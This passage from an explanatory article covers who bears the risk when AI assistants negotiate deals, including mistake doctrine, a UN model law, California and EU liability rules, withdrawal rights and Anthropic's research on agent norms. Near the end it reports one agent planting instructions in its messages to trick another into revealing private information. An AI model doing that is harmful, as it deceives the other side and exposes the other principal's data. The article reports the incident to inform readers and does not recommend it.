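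The majority's test fits fixed programs, whose behavior follows from choices the programmer made. It is hard to apply to Ben's assistant, because nobody chose in advance which bids it would accept. Ben may have written only "get a good price", and the model's maker has never heard of the ticket. But a language model may leave better evidence than B2C2's program did. If the assistant wrote in its log that Ana's bid must be a mistake and then quickly accepted it, Ana's lawyer would have a strong argument that Ben's side took advantage of her. Mance's approach would be simpler for assistants, because it wouldn't depend on whose knowledge counts.

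A model law on automated contracting, adopted by the United Nations' trade law commission in 2024, takes a similar approach. Under one provision, if a program does something its owner could not reasonably have expected, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party cannot rely on that action. The provision has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

### Who pays, and what an assistant owes the other side

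Even if Ana is bound to a bad deal with Ben, she may have a claim against her assistant's maker. That depends largely on the maker's terms of service and on whether the product or her instructions were at fault. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still deny fault. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software but exclude purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a bicycle.

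For ordinary purchases, an older consumer right may be more useful. EU customers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that an assistant made a mistake. Since June 2026, businesses selling through a website or app have had to provide a clear way to withdraw online. The right doesn't cover sales between private individuals, such as Ben's bicycle, or tickets for a particular date.

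Companies are also considering how an assistant should treat the other side. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. According to Colliander's detailed account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), Anthropic was considering how often an agent should consult its principal, and how to make it wary of other agents without making it "paranoid". It had also explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and rules. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic was studying norms for negotiations between models and declined to comment.

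A signed document could help Ana show that her assistant exceeded its instructions. It wouldn't necessarily release her from a deal, because Ben may have had no way of knowing about a private limit. Unless a protocol lets Ben's assistant check her assistant's authority, the document mainly helps in a dispute between Ana and her assistant's maker.

Anthropic's book-trading experiment suggests that an agent can consider the other side's interests without losing much. Colliander reports that half of the agents for 201 employees were told to be ruthless, while the others also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the gain from switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one. However, strangers may be less restrained than these colleagues. In one negotiation that Vaccaro ran between agents,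 one tried to trick the other into revealing private information by planting instructions in the messages it sent.

Anthropic's researchers also compare agents with human brokers. A US stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. A similar duty to seek the best price would give Ana grounds to complain if her assistant accepted poor terms within her price limit, although she would need access to both sides' records to prove it.
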